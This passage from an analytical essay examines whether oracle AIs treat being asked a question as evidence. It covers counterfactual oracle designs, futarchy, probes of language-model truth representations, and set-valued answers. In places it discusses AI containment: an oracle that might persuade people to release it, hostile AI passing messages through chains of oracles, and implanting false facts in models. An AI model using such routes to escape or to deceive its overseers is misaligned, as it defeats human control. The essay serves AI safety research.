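Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, in which someone wants to look up a record without letting the database's owner know which one. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, in *Private Information Retrieval*, report that with a single database, complete privacy requires downloading all of it. Toledo, Danezis and Goldberg (2016), in *Lower-Cost ϵ-Private Information Retrieval*, measure leaks with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the owner's observations are if the user wants one record with how probable they are if the user wants another. If users request the record they want along with some random ones, the owner can rule out every record they didn't request, so the ratio has no upper limit. If they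 request every record, the ratio is exactly 1, because the owner sees the same requests whichever record they want.

An oracle can learn from which questions it is asked. Suppose an engine has one of ten equally likely faults, and the examiner knows which. The examiner tests the oracle by asking about that fault and four others chosen at random. If the oracle knows how the examiner chooses, it can rule out the five faults the examiner left out, so it gives each of the other five a probability of 20 percent. If the examiner had asked about all ten, it would have given each 10 percent.

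Alice doesn't need complete secrecy, since a ratio of 1.5 hardly matters when her chance of winning is one in a million. If she asks about everything on a fixed list, she no longer needs decoys, because she isn't choosing which questions to ask.

### Questions on a schedule

Some forecasters already answer questions of this kind. Every quarter, the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for the probability that inflation-adjusted US output will fall in that quarter and in each of the next four. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index* tracks the answers for the following quarter back to late 1968. The index was 32 percent in February 2001, the month before a recession began, and 24 percent at the end of 2025.

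The economists would have received the same question in February 2001 even if the economy had been booming, so their answer of 32 percent reflects what they knew about the economy, not a guess about why they were being asked. If the government had unexpectedly called them that month with the same question, they might well have wondered what it knew.

The doctor from the earlier examples could do this too, by asking the oracle about all 10,000 of her patients before she examines any of them. It would answer 1 percent each time, and she could safely update on the symptom afterwards to get 17 percent. This takes 10,000 questions instead of the 476 she would otherwise ask, but hiding each of those 476 among a thousand questions would take 476,000.

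A legal duty to ask can also remove the clue, provided the duty doesn't depend on the answer. If the law requires the regulator to ask about every bank each month, the oracle learns nothing about a bank's health from being asked. But if the law requires a question only after a bad inspection, the question reveals the bad result, unless the oracle already knows it. The regulator also has to keep to the schedule, because a second question about the same bank in one month would be evidence about that bank's health.

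The main drawback is that someone has to think of the question in advance. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the survey doesn't cover the probability of a recession, only the probability of falling output in each quarter. Anyone who wants the probability of a recession has to estimate it from those answers or ask separately. Nobody would have included a question about a body in a particular trash can in Detroit on a routine list.

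### Betting on proposals

Another comment on the post applies the problem to betting markets. If people use a market to make a decision, bettors should update on the fact that someone asked the question. The comment adds that a legal requirement or normal practice could reduce this effect a lot, "as in the original futarchy proposal."

Under *futarchy*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000, voters choose a measure of national welfare, and bettors estimate what it would be with and without each proposed policy. A policy becomes law if bettors clearly expect it to increase national welfare. Hanson explains in *Futarchy* that these estimates can come from bets that are called off if their condition isn't met.

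The comment is only partly right about the proposal. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) does describe some markets that run on a fixed rule. A company would always have a market in its shares conditional on dismissing its chief executive, and a central bank would have weekly markets on whether to raise, lower or keep interest rates. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, Hanson had already suggested a market like the first for every stock. Bettors could infer nothing about a company from the existence of a market that every company has.

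National policies are different, because someone has to propose them. Hanson's 2007 paper suggests a $100,000 fee, refunded tenfold if the policy passes, and *Open-Source Government* (Hanson 2009) also describes a deposit with a tenfold refund. Someone interested only in the money would want at least a 10 percent chance of approval before paying, so a proposal is some evidence of what its author believes. None of the 33 objections Hanson answers in the 2007 paper concerns this evidence.

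A question that carries information may not do much harm. Suppose a flood would reduce a country's welfare by 40 points without flood defences and by 10 points with them, and building the defences would reduce it by 5 whether or not a flood came. If the chance of a flood is 10 percent, the expected loss is 4 points without the defences and 6 with them, so the country shouldn't build them. Then someone proposes building them, and bettors suspect that this person has seen a worrying report from an engineer. They raise the chance of a flood to 30 percent, which makes the expected loss 12 points without the defences and 8 with them. Both estimates of welfare have fallen, but comparing them still makes sense because they rest on the same evidence. If the bettors have judged the clue correctly, the country is right to build the defences.

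Someone who had read the report could still count it twice, as the doctor did with her patient's symptom.

### Learning from the decision

The published argument about futarchy mostly concerns a related effect that Hanson calls *decision selection bias*, in which bettors learn from the decision instead of the question. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey ran, based on an idea by the blogger Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People bet on both coins, and a day before betting closes they find out which kind B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other.

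Before it is revealed what kind of coin B is, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But a bet on B will normally count only if B turns out to be the coin that always lands heads, so the bet is worth almost the full $1 prize. Bettors therefore pushed B's price far above A's. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that a conditional market shows how likely an outcome is if we observe an action, not how likely it would be if we took that action.

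Hanson agrees that the price of B is badly biased, but blames this on news that arrives after people set the price and then affects the decision. The 2007 paper recommends letting well-informed insiders bet, or letting the market make the decision directly, with a short and clearly announced period for deciding. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these remedies don't work, and gives the example of a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. A country that approved such an expensive statue might well be prosperous, so bettors could expect high welfare if it were built, even if the statue itself did slight harm.

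Randomness offers a cleaner solution. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to make the decision. Bets that count only in that case are free of the bias, because the decision then reveals nothing about what anyone knew. To limit the losses from random decisions, Hanson suggests that the government could instead randomly reject about 5 percent of the changes it would have accepted. A commenter asks whether the bets would still have to be conditional on a random decision. The decoy formula suggests that they would, because mixing random rejections with deliberate ones only weakens the clue that a rejection gives, while betting on the random cases alone removes it.

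### Reading the answer without asking

None of this would be necessary if the asker could read the oracle's probability directly. The nearest existing tool is a *probe*. Researchers show a language model statements they know to be true or false, record the activity inside the network, and train a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether a statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to decoding brain scans, except that researchers can record every artificial neuron exactly. It reports that a simple probe can detect whether a statement is true from activity in the early to middle stages of processing. The probes in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) were most accurate in the middle layers.

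But somebody still has to show the model the statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a probe as using the internal states that arise while the model processes a statement. A model that sees "Alice won the lottery" may take this as a clue, just as Bob did when Alice asked him. An assertion may even be a stronger clue than a question, because people usually assert things they believe. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment in which one language model's assertion could shift another's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

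If a language model started from the prior answer, as Bob did, and adjusted it layer by layer, a probe in the right place might detect the prior answer before the model adjusted it. Nobody appears to have looked for this. Many probes would be too late to detect it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), for example, probes the model's activity just before it answers, when it has already processed the whole prompt.

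*Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models, either through the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents. With both methods, ordinary truth probes often classed the false facts as true and the corresponding correct ones as false. If false facts in a prompt can sway a probe, a clue in the question could too.

The researchers then trained probes to separate implanted facts from genuine ones. The probes worked for most false facts, but not for the most plausible ones that the models had learned from documents. Perhaps researchers could also train a probe to detect when an oracle updates on the question it is asked, but sensible inferences about the asker might be the hardest updates to detect.

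Probes also may not measure probabilities. They learn to sort statements into true and false, but the mechanic wants to know whether the oracle's prior answer is 10 percent or 30. According to *Not One Belief*, signals of truthfulness transfer poorly between datasets, and a probe may learn to do the sorting itself instead of revealing what the model represents. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal direction that best predicted a model's accuracy was almost unrelated to the one behind the confidence it expressed. It isn't clear which direction, if either, would represent the oracle's P(X | K).

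Another comment on the post suggests working out how the oracle would behave if someone asked, without ever asking. This doesn't necessarily give the prior answer. A perfect prediction of what Bob would say to Alice is still 1 in 2,000, unless the imagined Bob can tell that nobody has really asked him.

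## Does a counterfactual oracle avoid the problem?

If the oracle in Alice and Bob's story were a counterfactual oracle, Alice would still ask her question, but the oracle would answer as if nobody would read the reply.

### Reward only when nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it acts to maximize its reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, which would bring the maximum reward. Its keepers could make it harmless by always switching it off, without a reward, before anyone reads the answer. But then it would have no incentive to answer truthfully.

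Their design gives it a reason in a small share of cases. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer, o.
2. With some small probability, say 1 percent, an *erasure* occurs. This is the event Z.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
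4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S(F, o) is the answer's score. The oracle gets no reward for persuading a reader to release it, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

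S has to be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the average reward is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. The simplest example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Its average over the erased cases is

−Var(F | Z) − (E(F | Z) − o)²

The first term measures how widely F varies when nobody sees the answer, which the oracle can't change. The second term reaches its minimum of zero only when o = E(F | Z), the expected value of F given an erasure. Suppose a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 8. Answering 6 gives the oracle an average penalty of 4, while answering 8 gives it a penalty of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. Because erasures are rare, these penalties are all scaled down by the same factor, so the best answer stays the same.

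If F is 1 when the event X happens and 0 when it doesn't, the oracle reports the probability of X given an erasure. Since nobody reads an erased answer, it can't change the outcome, so the oracle has no self-fulfilling prophecies to choose between.

All this requires a scorer that can check the answer and that the oracle cannot tamper with. Asking whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if doctors will try the treatment after an erasure. For a question about which research team to fund, *Contest* suggests promising to fund two randomly chosen teams if an erasure occurs, and comparing them after a year. The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* originally argued that a system that only measures the distance between an answer and the truth would rule out tampering. After a commenter objected that any such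 system is still a physical object, the post's author added a note saying they had changed their mind.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network, which had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the first company made a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If people did see it, investors and customers responded, and the profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6.

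The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its only input was which company the question was about. It learned only from the erased episodes. Its error fell to zero on those episodes but not on the predictions people read, because it was still forecasting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

The paper shows this second error only as a curve, but the rules imply that it should settle at an average squared error of about 19 if people ask about all the companies equally often. A perfectly trained network predicts the hidden profit, and the real profit turns out 30 percent higher. A prediction that came true after people read it would have to be much higher. For the company with a hidden profit of 6, it would be 10.5, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5.

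So the network ignored the effect of its own answers, as intended, but the experiment could not have revealed a query update. Each company's place in the list determined its hidden profit, so a person's reason for asking could not provide evidence about that profit.

### Other versions of the design

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the design as a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The diagram contains two copies of the world, the real one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle's reward depends only on the second copy. The answer still affects the real world, but the real world doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence events.

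In Holtman (2021), *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the erasures are imaginary. The oracle works out the best answer for a model world in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. People therefore see every answer, but the oracle has to predict a situation that never appears in its records. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received the answer to a different question, since that answer would have told them no more about this question than a blank screen would.

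A third version needs no reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a system that reads a history of observations and predicts the next one. To make it counterfactual, its designers end the history with a message saying that an erasure has occurred. They can also compare its predictions with and without the message to see how much the answer would change the outcome.

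### The question survives the erasure

All of these versions keep the question. In Holtman's, for example, the model world starts from the same state as the real one, including the question just asked. Armstrong's sequence predictor keeps its whole history and adds to it. What follows is derived from these designs, but none of the papers states it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the oracle's answer as an expectation given Z. Written out in full for an event X, it is P(X | K, A, Z), because the oracle also knows K and has been asked the question. The question still multiplies the odds of X by its likelihood ratio, which is now

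P(A | X, K, Z) / P(A | not-X, K, Z)

Erasing the answer doesn't bring this ratio closer to 1. In the lottery, a random erasure is independent of which ticket won and of Alice's decision to ask, so the ratio is still 500 and the answer is still 1 in 2,000.

The same thing happens if the oracle starts with no view of its askers and learns from its rewards. In the earlier garage example, 53 percent of the engines that mechanics asked about later failed. Random erasures leave that share about the same, so answering 53 percent still earns more reward than answering with the prior of 10 percent. The reward therefore trains the oracle to make the query update.

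According to *Counterfactual Oracles*, an erasure just means that the system has picked the current episode for training. The post quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues for picking episodes at random because training episodes can't differ noticeably from the others if the system can't predict which ones will count. This protects the oracle from learning habits that fail when people start using it. But it also means that the training questions come from the same people, with the same reasons for asking, as the questions whose answers people read. If those people asked about every engine on a fixed schedule, the oracle would give the prior answer, but only because the schedule would make the likelihood ratio 1.

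Scoring could also add a clue to the answer, through the logical leakage that affects forecasting tests. If operators asked whether a bridge would collapse within ten years but scored only the questions that had resolved after one year, the correct answer to every scored question would be "yes", because only a collapse could settle the question that early. Armstrong and O'Rourke's scorer avoids this by waiting for the outcome, which could take ten years here.

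The two effects can also combine. A counterfactual oracle asked about the regulator's troubled bank answers 11 percent. Depositors panic at 5 percent, so publishing the answer raises the chance of failure to 90 percent. If the regulator had picked the bank at random, the oracle would have answered about 3 percent, and publishing that would have lowered the chance to 2 percent. The oracle has no incentive to cause a run in either case, but in the first, the clue in the question raises its honest answer above the level at which depositors panic.

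### Asking again after an erasure

Users of a counterfactual oracle get no answer 1 percent of the time, and they will naturally want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle may predict that the question will be repeated.

The bank shows how much this matters. Suppose the regulator always puts the question to a second oracle if the first answer is erased, and publishes whatever comes back. The second oracle answers 11 percent, as if nobody will read it. There is a 99 percent chance that the regulator does read and publish it, which starts the run. So in the world where its own answer is erased, the first oracle should expect the bank to fail with probability

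0.01 × 11% + 0.99 × 90% ≈ 89%

It therefore answers 89 percent. When the regulator publishes that answer, the bank has a 90 percent chance of failing, so a design meant to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies produces something very close to one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's terms, the regulator wanted an expectation conditional on both answers being erased, but the first oracle gave one conditional only on its own answer being erased.

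A rule against asking again works only if the oracle expects people to keep it. If the oracle sees even a 20 percent chance that the regulator will break the rule, its first answer rises from 11 percent to about 27 percent. The oracle's expectation can depend on the question. It may reasonably assume that nobody will bother to repeat a question about next week's rainfall, but a regulator with a failing bank is under more pressure to ask again.

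Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would probably repeat their questions, perhaps in different words. Banning identical questions would not be enough, because the answer to a related question can reveal much of what the erasure was supposed to hide. For example, a ban on asking about the bank would still let the regulator ask whether its largest lender will lose money. During training, the oracle then learns about a world where people did, in effect, read its prediction.

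One remedy comes from a discussion in the comments on *Contest* about how a hostile future AI might pass messages back through a chain of oracles. If an oracle that forecasts N days ahead has an erasure, its operators would stop using oracles for N days. Since erasures are rare, insurance could compensate the customers. This might be tolerable for a forecast of next week's share prices. For a ten-year forecast, people would have to do without oracles for a decade, and it would be harder to convince an intelligent oracle that they would really do so.

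Designers could also have the oracle assume that any repeated questions will go unanswered too. But if each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of erasure, the chance of ten erasures in a row is 1 in 100 billion billion. The oracle would have almost no chance to learn from experience about a world where that happened, and an asker who had received no answer ten times might behave quite strangely.

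### An oracle that assumes it does not exist

Even if one answer is hidden, people can still consult the oracle again. Rubi and Johannes consider going further, with an oracle that describes a world in which it was never built, so nobody there could read its answer or ask it the question again.

But people in that world might build another oracle. Being asked an important question gives the oracle strong evidence that people want an oracle to answer it. Since it assumes that it doesn't exist, it predicts that they will build another one and ask that. The second oracle reasons the same way and predicts a third, and so on. Answers then pass back down the chain until they settle on a *fixed point*, a prediction that comes true when people read it.

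The company with a hidden profit of 6 illustrates this, though the combination is again a derivation. Without an oracle, the company would make 6. An oracle that predicts what happens when people read "6" answers 7.8. The next oracle predicts what happens when they read "7.8" and answers 8.88, and the one after that answers about 9.5. As the chain gets longer, the answers approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that the network in the experiment had avoided.

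Here the question affects the answer without providing any evidence about the company. Suppose the asker picked the company at random. Its hidden profit is 6 no matter how much people want to know it, but the oracle learns from the question that there is demand for predictions and expects somebody to meet it, so its prediction rises above the 6 it would otherwise have given.

An obvious fix is to ask the oracle about a world where nobody can build any oracle. Rubi and Johannes reply that such a world would differ so much from ours that the oracle's answers might be useless for some purposes. They suggest the answers could still include good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. They also see no way to train such an oracle, since no random process can resolve a few questions in a world where oracles are impossible. It also isn't clear what would count as an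 oracle, because ordinary forecasting programs can cause self-fulfilling prophecies too, and so can people, as in a speculative bubble.

A commenter on their post proposes a smaller change, in which the oracle assumes that oracles exist but that nobody can ever read their predictions. People would then have no reason to build a second oracle, because it would be no more useful than the first, and the imagined world would stay closer to the real one.

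Another commenter replies that people who got no answer from the first oracle would build one that worked. The commenter says a random erasure can stop one oracle from giving an answer, but the case where no oracle gives an answer would need a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would follow if a fact about how every such system worked were different. The original commenter answers that the oracle could treat unreadable predictions as something like a law of nature, just as Rubi and Johannes's version treats oracles as impossible.

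That answer seems to stop the regress in theory. If the law covers every oracle, people can't escape it by building a better one. But it has the same problem with training, because nobody can produce an episode in which the law holds. It also doesn't remove the ordinary update on being asked. A mechanic in a world of unreadable oracles would still ask mostly about engines that worried him, so being asked would still give the oracle reason to raise its estimate.

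Rubi and Johannes also suggest imagining a simpler oracle in place of the real one. If the simple oracle always predicted 5 for our company, the real oracle would work out what happens when people read "5", then answer 7.2. The chain ends after one step because the simple oracle doesn't try to predict anyone. This imagined world is also closer to ours, since people in it do get an answer. But someone has to choose the fixed prediction, and Rubi and Johannes warn that letting the real oracle influence that choice would be risky.

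### Oracles that predict each other

A chain of answers can form even if nobody asks the same oracle twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own prediction but expects people to read the other's.

Suppose the two laboratories ask about the company with a hidden profit of 6, and the market responds to whichever prediction it can see. When OpenAI's prediction is erased, the profit is 4.2 plus 60 percent of DeepMind's prediction. When DeepMind's is erased, the profit is 4.2 plus 60 percent of OpenAI's. Both conditions hold only if each oracle predicts 10.5, whereas either oracle alone would have predicted 6.

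When there are many oracles, hiding one oracle's answer hardly changes the world, so a counterfactual oracle predicts much the same thing as an ordinary one. If each oracle instead assumes that it alone doesn't exist, it predicts a world with one fewer oracle, where the remaining oracles make the same assumption, and so on until none are left. This chain of predictions has as many steps as there are oracles. It may stop before reaching a fixed point, but adding more oracles brings it closer.

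A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* points out that people could avoid this by using the same random number to decide erasures for every oracle. If two oracles each have an independent 1 percent chance of erasure, both answers are erased only once in 10,000 questions. If they share a random number, both are erased once in 100, and each oracle can learn what happens when neither answer appears. The laboratories would have to know about each other's questions and agree to erase their answers together, which competitors trying to predict the same market may not want to do.

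A counterfactual oracle can also treat being asked a question as evidence. If semiconductor prices matter enough for OpenAI to ask about them, DeepMind has probably asked as well. The oracle can infer this without any direct information about DeepMind.

### The right answer about the wrong world

Suppose that all this works, and the asker receives an honest prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that reading the prediction makes its premise false, as the asker knew it would when she asked. If her beliefs affect the outcome, the answer "describes the wrong world".

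*Contest* had already acknowledged that the answer might not mean anything real to us because it concerns a world we don't live in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", still uses this idea. It suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. It notes that the system could give any answer if this assumption contradicted its data. As a further precaution, a second copy of the system would judge whether revealing the first copy's answer might do harm.

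More recent work on the programme relies less on an imagined deletion. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim for a system that has no stake in the outcome to begin with, because its training never rewards it for the effects of its deployed answers.

Heitzig's objection matters more for some questions than for others. It hardly matters for the lottery, where no answer can change the draw. For the company, the gap is between a prediction of 6 and a profit of 7.8, and for the bank, it is between 11 percent and 90 percent. Sometimes, though, people want a prediction about the counterfactual world. Holtman observes that when we ask about future dangers, we want predictions that will prove false because we acted on them. For example, a town may ask how likely a flood is if it does nothing. An oracle would serve the town poorly if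 it answered "very unlikely" because it predicted that the town would read a warning and build a wall.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig wants the oracle to predict the real world, in which people do read the answer, but then several answers may come true. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer, and their money and her own effort depend on it. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. Announcing 0.8 would also come true, but it is unstable, since a slightly lower figure would lead towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one towards 0.9.

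An oracle that has to give one number must choose between these futures, and nothing in the question determines which it should choose. A capable system might learn to exploit any rule for choosing, perhaps because it scores better when the world is easy to predict. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, which is why people ask for them, and tries instead to remove the oracle's choice.

The oracle would answer with a set of probabilities. It isn't enough to require that the set contain the probability that results from announcing it. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass this test, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The range from 0 to 1 always passes, but it gives no information.

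Heitzig's stricter test allows for readers who take only part of the answer seriously. An investor who hears "0.1 or 0.9" may decide to believe the 0.9. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C. The set must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities. Whichever subset people adopt, the resulting probability must be in the set, and every probability in the set must result from people adopting some subset. The empty subset counts, and represents the oracle giving no answer. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest set that meets these conditions always exists, so the oracle can report that one without choosing.

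The oracle can build the set step by step, starting with the chance of success without any answer. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup, that chance is 0.4, so 0.4 goes in first. Announcing 0.4 would discourage people a little and lower the chance to about 0.31, so 0.31 goes in next. The oracle then considers every combination of the figures it has collected, adds the results to the set, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the figures approach a limit without reaching it, the limit goes in too. The final set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, and scattered points from there up to 0.40.

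This is awkward to tell a founder. It also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because the process starts below 0.8 and falls towards 0.1. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling figure from the start, which gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. The variant treats all the possible futures alike, but its range is much less informative. If the oracle announced this range, the uncertainty would unsettle the founder and her chance of success would be about 0.41.

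The result is simpler if the answer has to be an interval. Heitzig proves that, under certain conditions, the interval runs from the probability with no answer to the self-fulfilling figure reached by starting there and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability that would result from announcing it. For a startup like this one, that would be 0.1 to 0.4. The conditions are that people's reactions change smoothly, that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those its individual figures would provoke. The set in the worked example is irregular because the example breaks the last condition.

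In practice, the set is hard to calculate because the oracle needs to know how people would react to answers it never gives, but it can observe only their reactions to the answers it gives. Heitzig lists this as an open question, along with whether the smallest set or the even-handed variant is the better answer.

The method also deals only with the answer effect. Heitzig proves that if no answer can change the outcome, the set contains only one number, the ordinary conditional probability. For an oracle that treats the question as evidence, that number is P(X | K, A), so Alice would still hear 1 in 2,000. Starting from the case where the oracle refuses to answer doesn't help either, because the oracle has still been asked.

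In the bank's case, the interval the oracle reports depends on the query update. Assume that depositors react to a range entirely on one side of 5 percent as they would to any single figure in it. After updating on the regulator's question, the oracle estimates an 11 percent chance of failure if it gives no answer. Publishing that figure would raise the chance to 90 percent, so the oracle reports 11 to 90 percent. If the regulator had picked the same bank at random, the estimate without an answer would be 3 percent, publishing it would lower the chance to 2 percent, and the oracle would report 2 to 3 percent.

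## Can an oracle be built that ignores being asked?

An oracle can learn when people tend to ask questions even if its answers are hidden, because its rewards still come from questions that people chose. Developers can change what it learns by changing which answers they score.

### Scoring every engine

Take the garage where 100 of 1,000 engines will fail this year, and mechanics ask about 50 of those and 45 of the other 900. Suppose the oracle has no other way to tell the engines apart, so it gives the same probability, q, for each. The Brier score penalises it by (1 − q)² when an engine fails and by q² when it survives. If developers score only the answers to mechanics' questions, the total penalty is

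50(1 − q)² + 45q²

This is lowest when q is 50/95, or about 53 percent. If the oracle has to give a number for every engine and the developers score all 1,000, the total is

100(1 − q)² + 900q²

and the best answer is 10 percent.

The same reasoning works for any event. Write p for the prior answer, P(X | K). An oracle that gets a score only when someone asks has an average penalty of

p × P(A | X, K) × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × P(A | not-X, K) × q²

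Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = p × P(A | X, K) / [p × P(A | X, K) + (1 − p) × P(A | not-X, K)]

By Bayes' rule, this is P(X | K, A). If developers score the oracle whether or not anyone asks, both asking probabilities drop out of the penalty and the best answer is p.

The argument does not depend on the Brier score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if a judge multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the true probability of each outcome times its weight, rescaled so that the total is one. If the weight is the probability that someone asks, given the outcome, this calculation is again Bayes' rule.

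Lerch and colleagues see a danger in such weights, because the public tends to judge forecasters only after disasters. In their simulation, adding 2.5 to every forecast from an ideal forecaster raised the mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96, but lowered it from 2.12 to 1.61 on the highest 5 percent of outcomes. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of a pundit who predicts a financial crisis and goes unnoticed while the economy does well, but gets television interviews if the crisis comes. Such forecasters speak before they know whether anyone will check, so they have to misstate their beliefs to benefit from the weighting. An oracle has already heard the question when it answers, so its answer of 53 percent is its honest opinion.

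Scoring the oracle on every engine produces the prior answer only if the oracle gives the same number whether or not someone asks about an engine. If it can tell which engines the mechanics asked about, it does best by answering 53 percent for those and 5.5 percent for the other 905. Its average Brier score is then 0.071, compared with 0.090 if it answers 10 percent for every engine.

Developers can prevent this by asking the training questions themselves, about either every engine or a random sample. More generally, they need to choose training questions independently of the outcomes, given what the oracle can see. They could ask only about old engines, for example, as long as each question states the engine's age. But if a developer picks an engine because it is knocking and leaves the knock out of the question, the oracle will learn to treat being asked about an engine as evidence that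 something is wrong with it. The forecasting questions that language models wrote from news reports fell far short of this requirement.

If developers have only the mechanics' questions to train on, they can correct for the selection by weighting the scores. Mechanics ask about half of the engines that will fail and a twentieth of the rest, so each failure should count twice and each survival 20 times. The 50 failures then count as 100 and the 45 survivals as 900, so the best answer is again 10 percent. But to know these weights, the developers need outcomes for engines that nobody asked about.

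The developers can check the result by grouping the oracle's answers by forecast, as Tichy recommends. If the oracle ignores being asked, about 10 percent of all the engines to which it gives a 10 percent chance of failure should fail, even though 53 percent of those that mechanics ask about will. Grouping by outcome would mislead them. Tichy points out that a supermarket item that sold nothing on a given day always had too high a forecast, since nobody forecasts negative sales.

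### Choosing a policy before hearing the question

A comment on *The Observer Effect for belief measurement* compares the oracle's position to a variant of Transparent Newcomb, a puzzle from decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers you two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if the predictor expected you to take that box alone on seeing it full. You see the $1 million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

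According to Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, the two standard theories of rational choice, evidential and causal decision theory, both recommend taking both boxes. *Updateless* decision theories evaluate policies from the point of view of someone who has not yet seen the boxes. From that point of view, taking only the full box is the best policy, because people who follow it are the ones who find the million there.

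The comment imagines someone who sees an *empty* box and still takes only that one. This makes sense if the predictor fills the box only for people who would do so, because such a person faces an empty box only in the predictor's reasoning. The suggestion to work out an oracle's answer without asking it is based on the same idea. The oracle in the imagined case would know that nobody had really asked, so the question would not be evidence.

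But the asker still has to decide which answers to work out. If mechanics work out answers only for engines that worry them, the oracle can treat the calculation as a clue, just as it would a question. The commenter concedes that working out the answer may affect the oracle's prior. Mechanics could avoid giving this clue by working out an answer for every engine, but then they might as well ask about every engine.

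Making the oracle updateless doesn't change its answer if developers score it only when someone asks. An updateless oracle fixes its answer to every possible question before it hears any of them, choosing the answers with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty for its answer about an engine is the one worked out above, so it commits to saying 53 percent.

In Newcomb's puzzle, your policy affects whether the box is full. Bob's policy for answering Alice affects neither her ticket nor, presumably, her decision to ask. When a policy affects nothing but the score, the best answer to each question is the probability given that someone asked it. An updateless oracle therefore gives the same answers as an oracle that hears the question and updates. What matters is the scoring and whether the answer can vary:

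| Engines the developers score | Can the answer depend on being asked? | Best answer when a mechanic asks |
|---|---|---|
| Only those mechanics ask about | Makes no difference | 53% |
| All 1,000 | Yes | 53% |
| All 1,000 | No | 10% |

### Treating the question as an intervention

A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but not if someone has pushed the needle down. Researchers who study causation call the push an *intervention*, and write do(A) when something outside the system brings A about, cutting A off from its usual causes. An oracle that reported P(X | K, do(A)) would treat the question as if someone had forced it to be asked, regardless of the state of the world.

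*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses this distinction to explain a mistake that AI systems can make when they imitate people. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can infer that the prize is there.

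Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability is still 1/2. To avoid this "self-delusion", the model has to drop the factor in Bayes' rule for how likely the expert would be to open box 1 given each location of the prize, but it can still update on what it finds inside the box.

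Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The model had learned from an expert who usually chose the best machine. When it treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs shown, but it ended up favouring the best machine in all three runs shown where it treated them as interventions.

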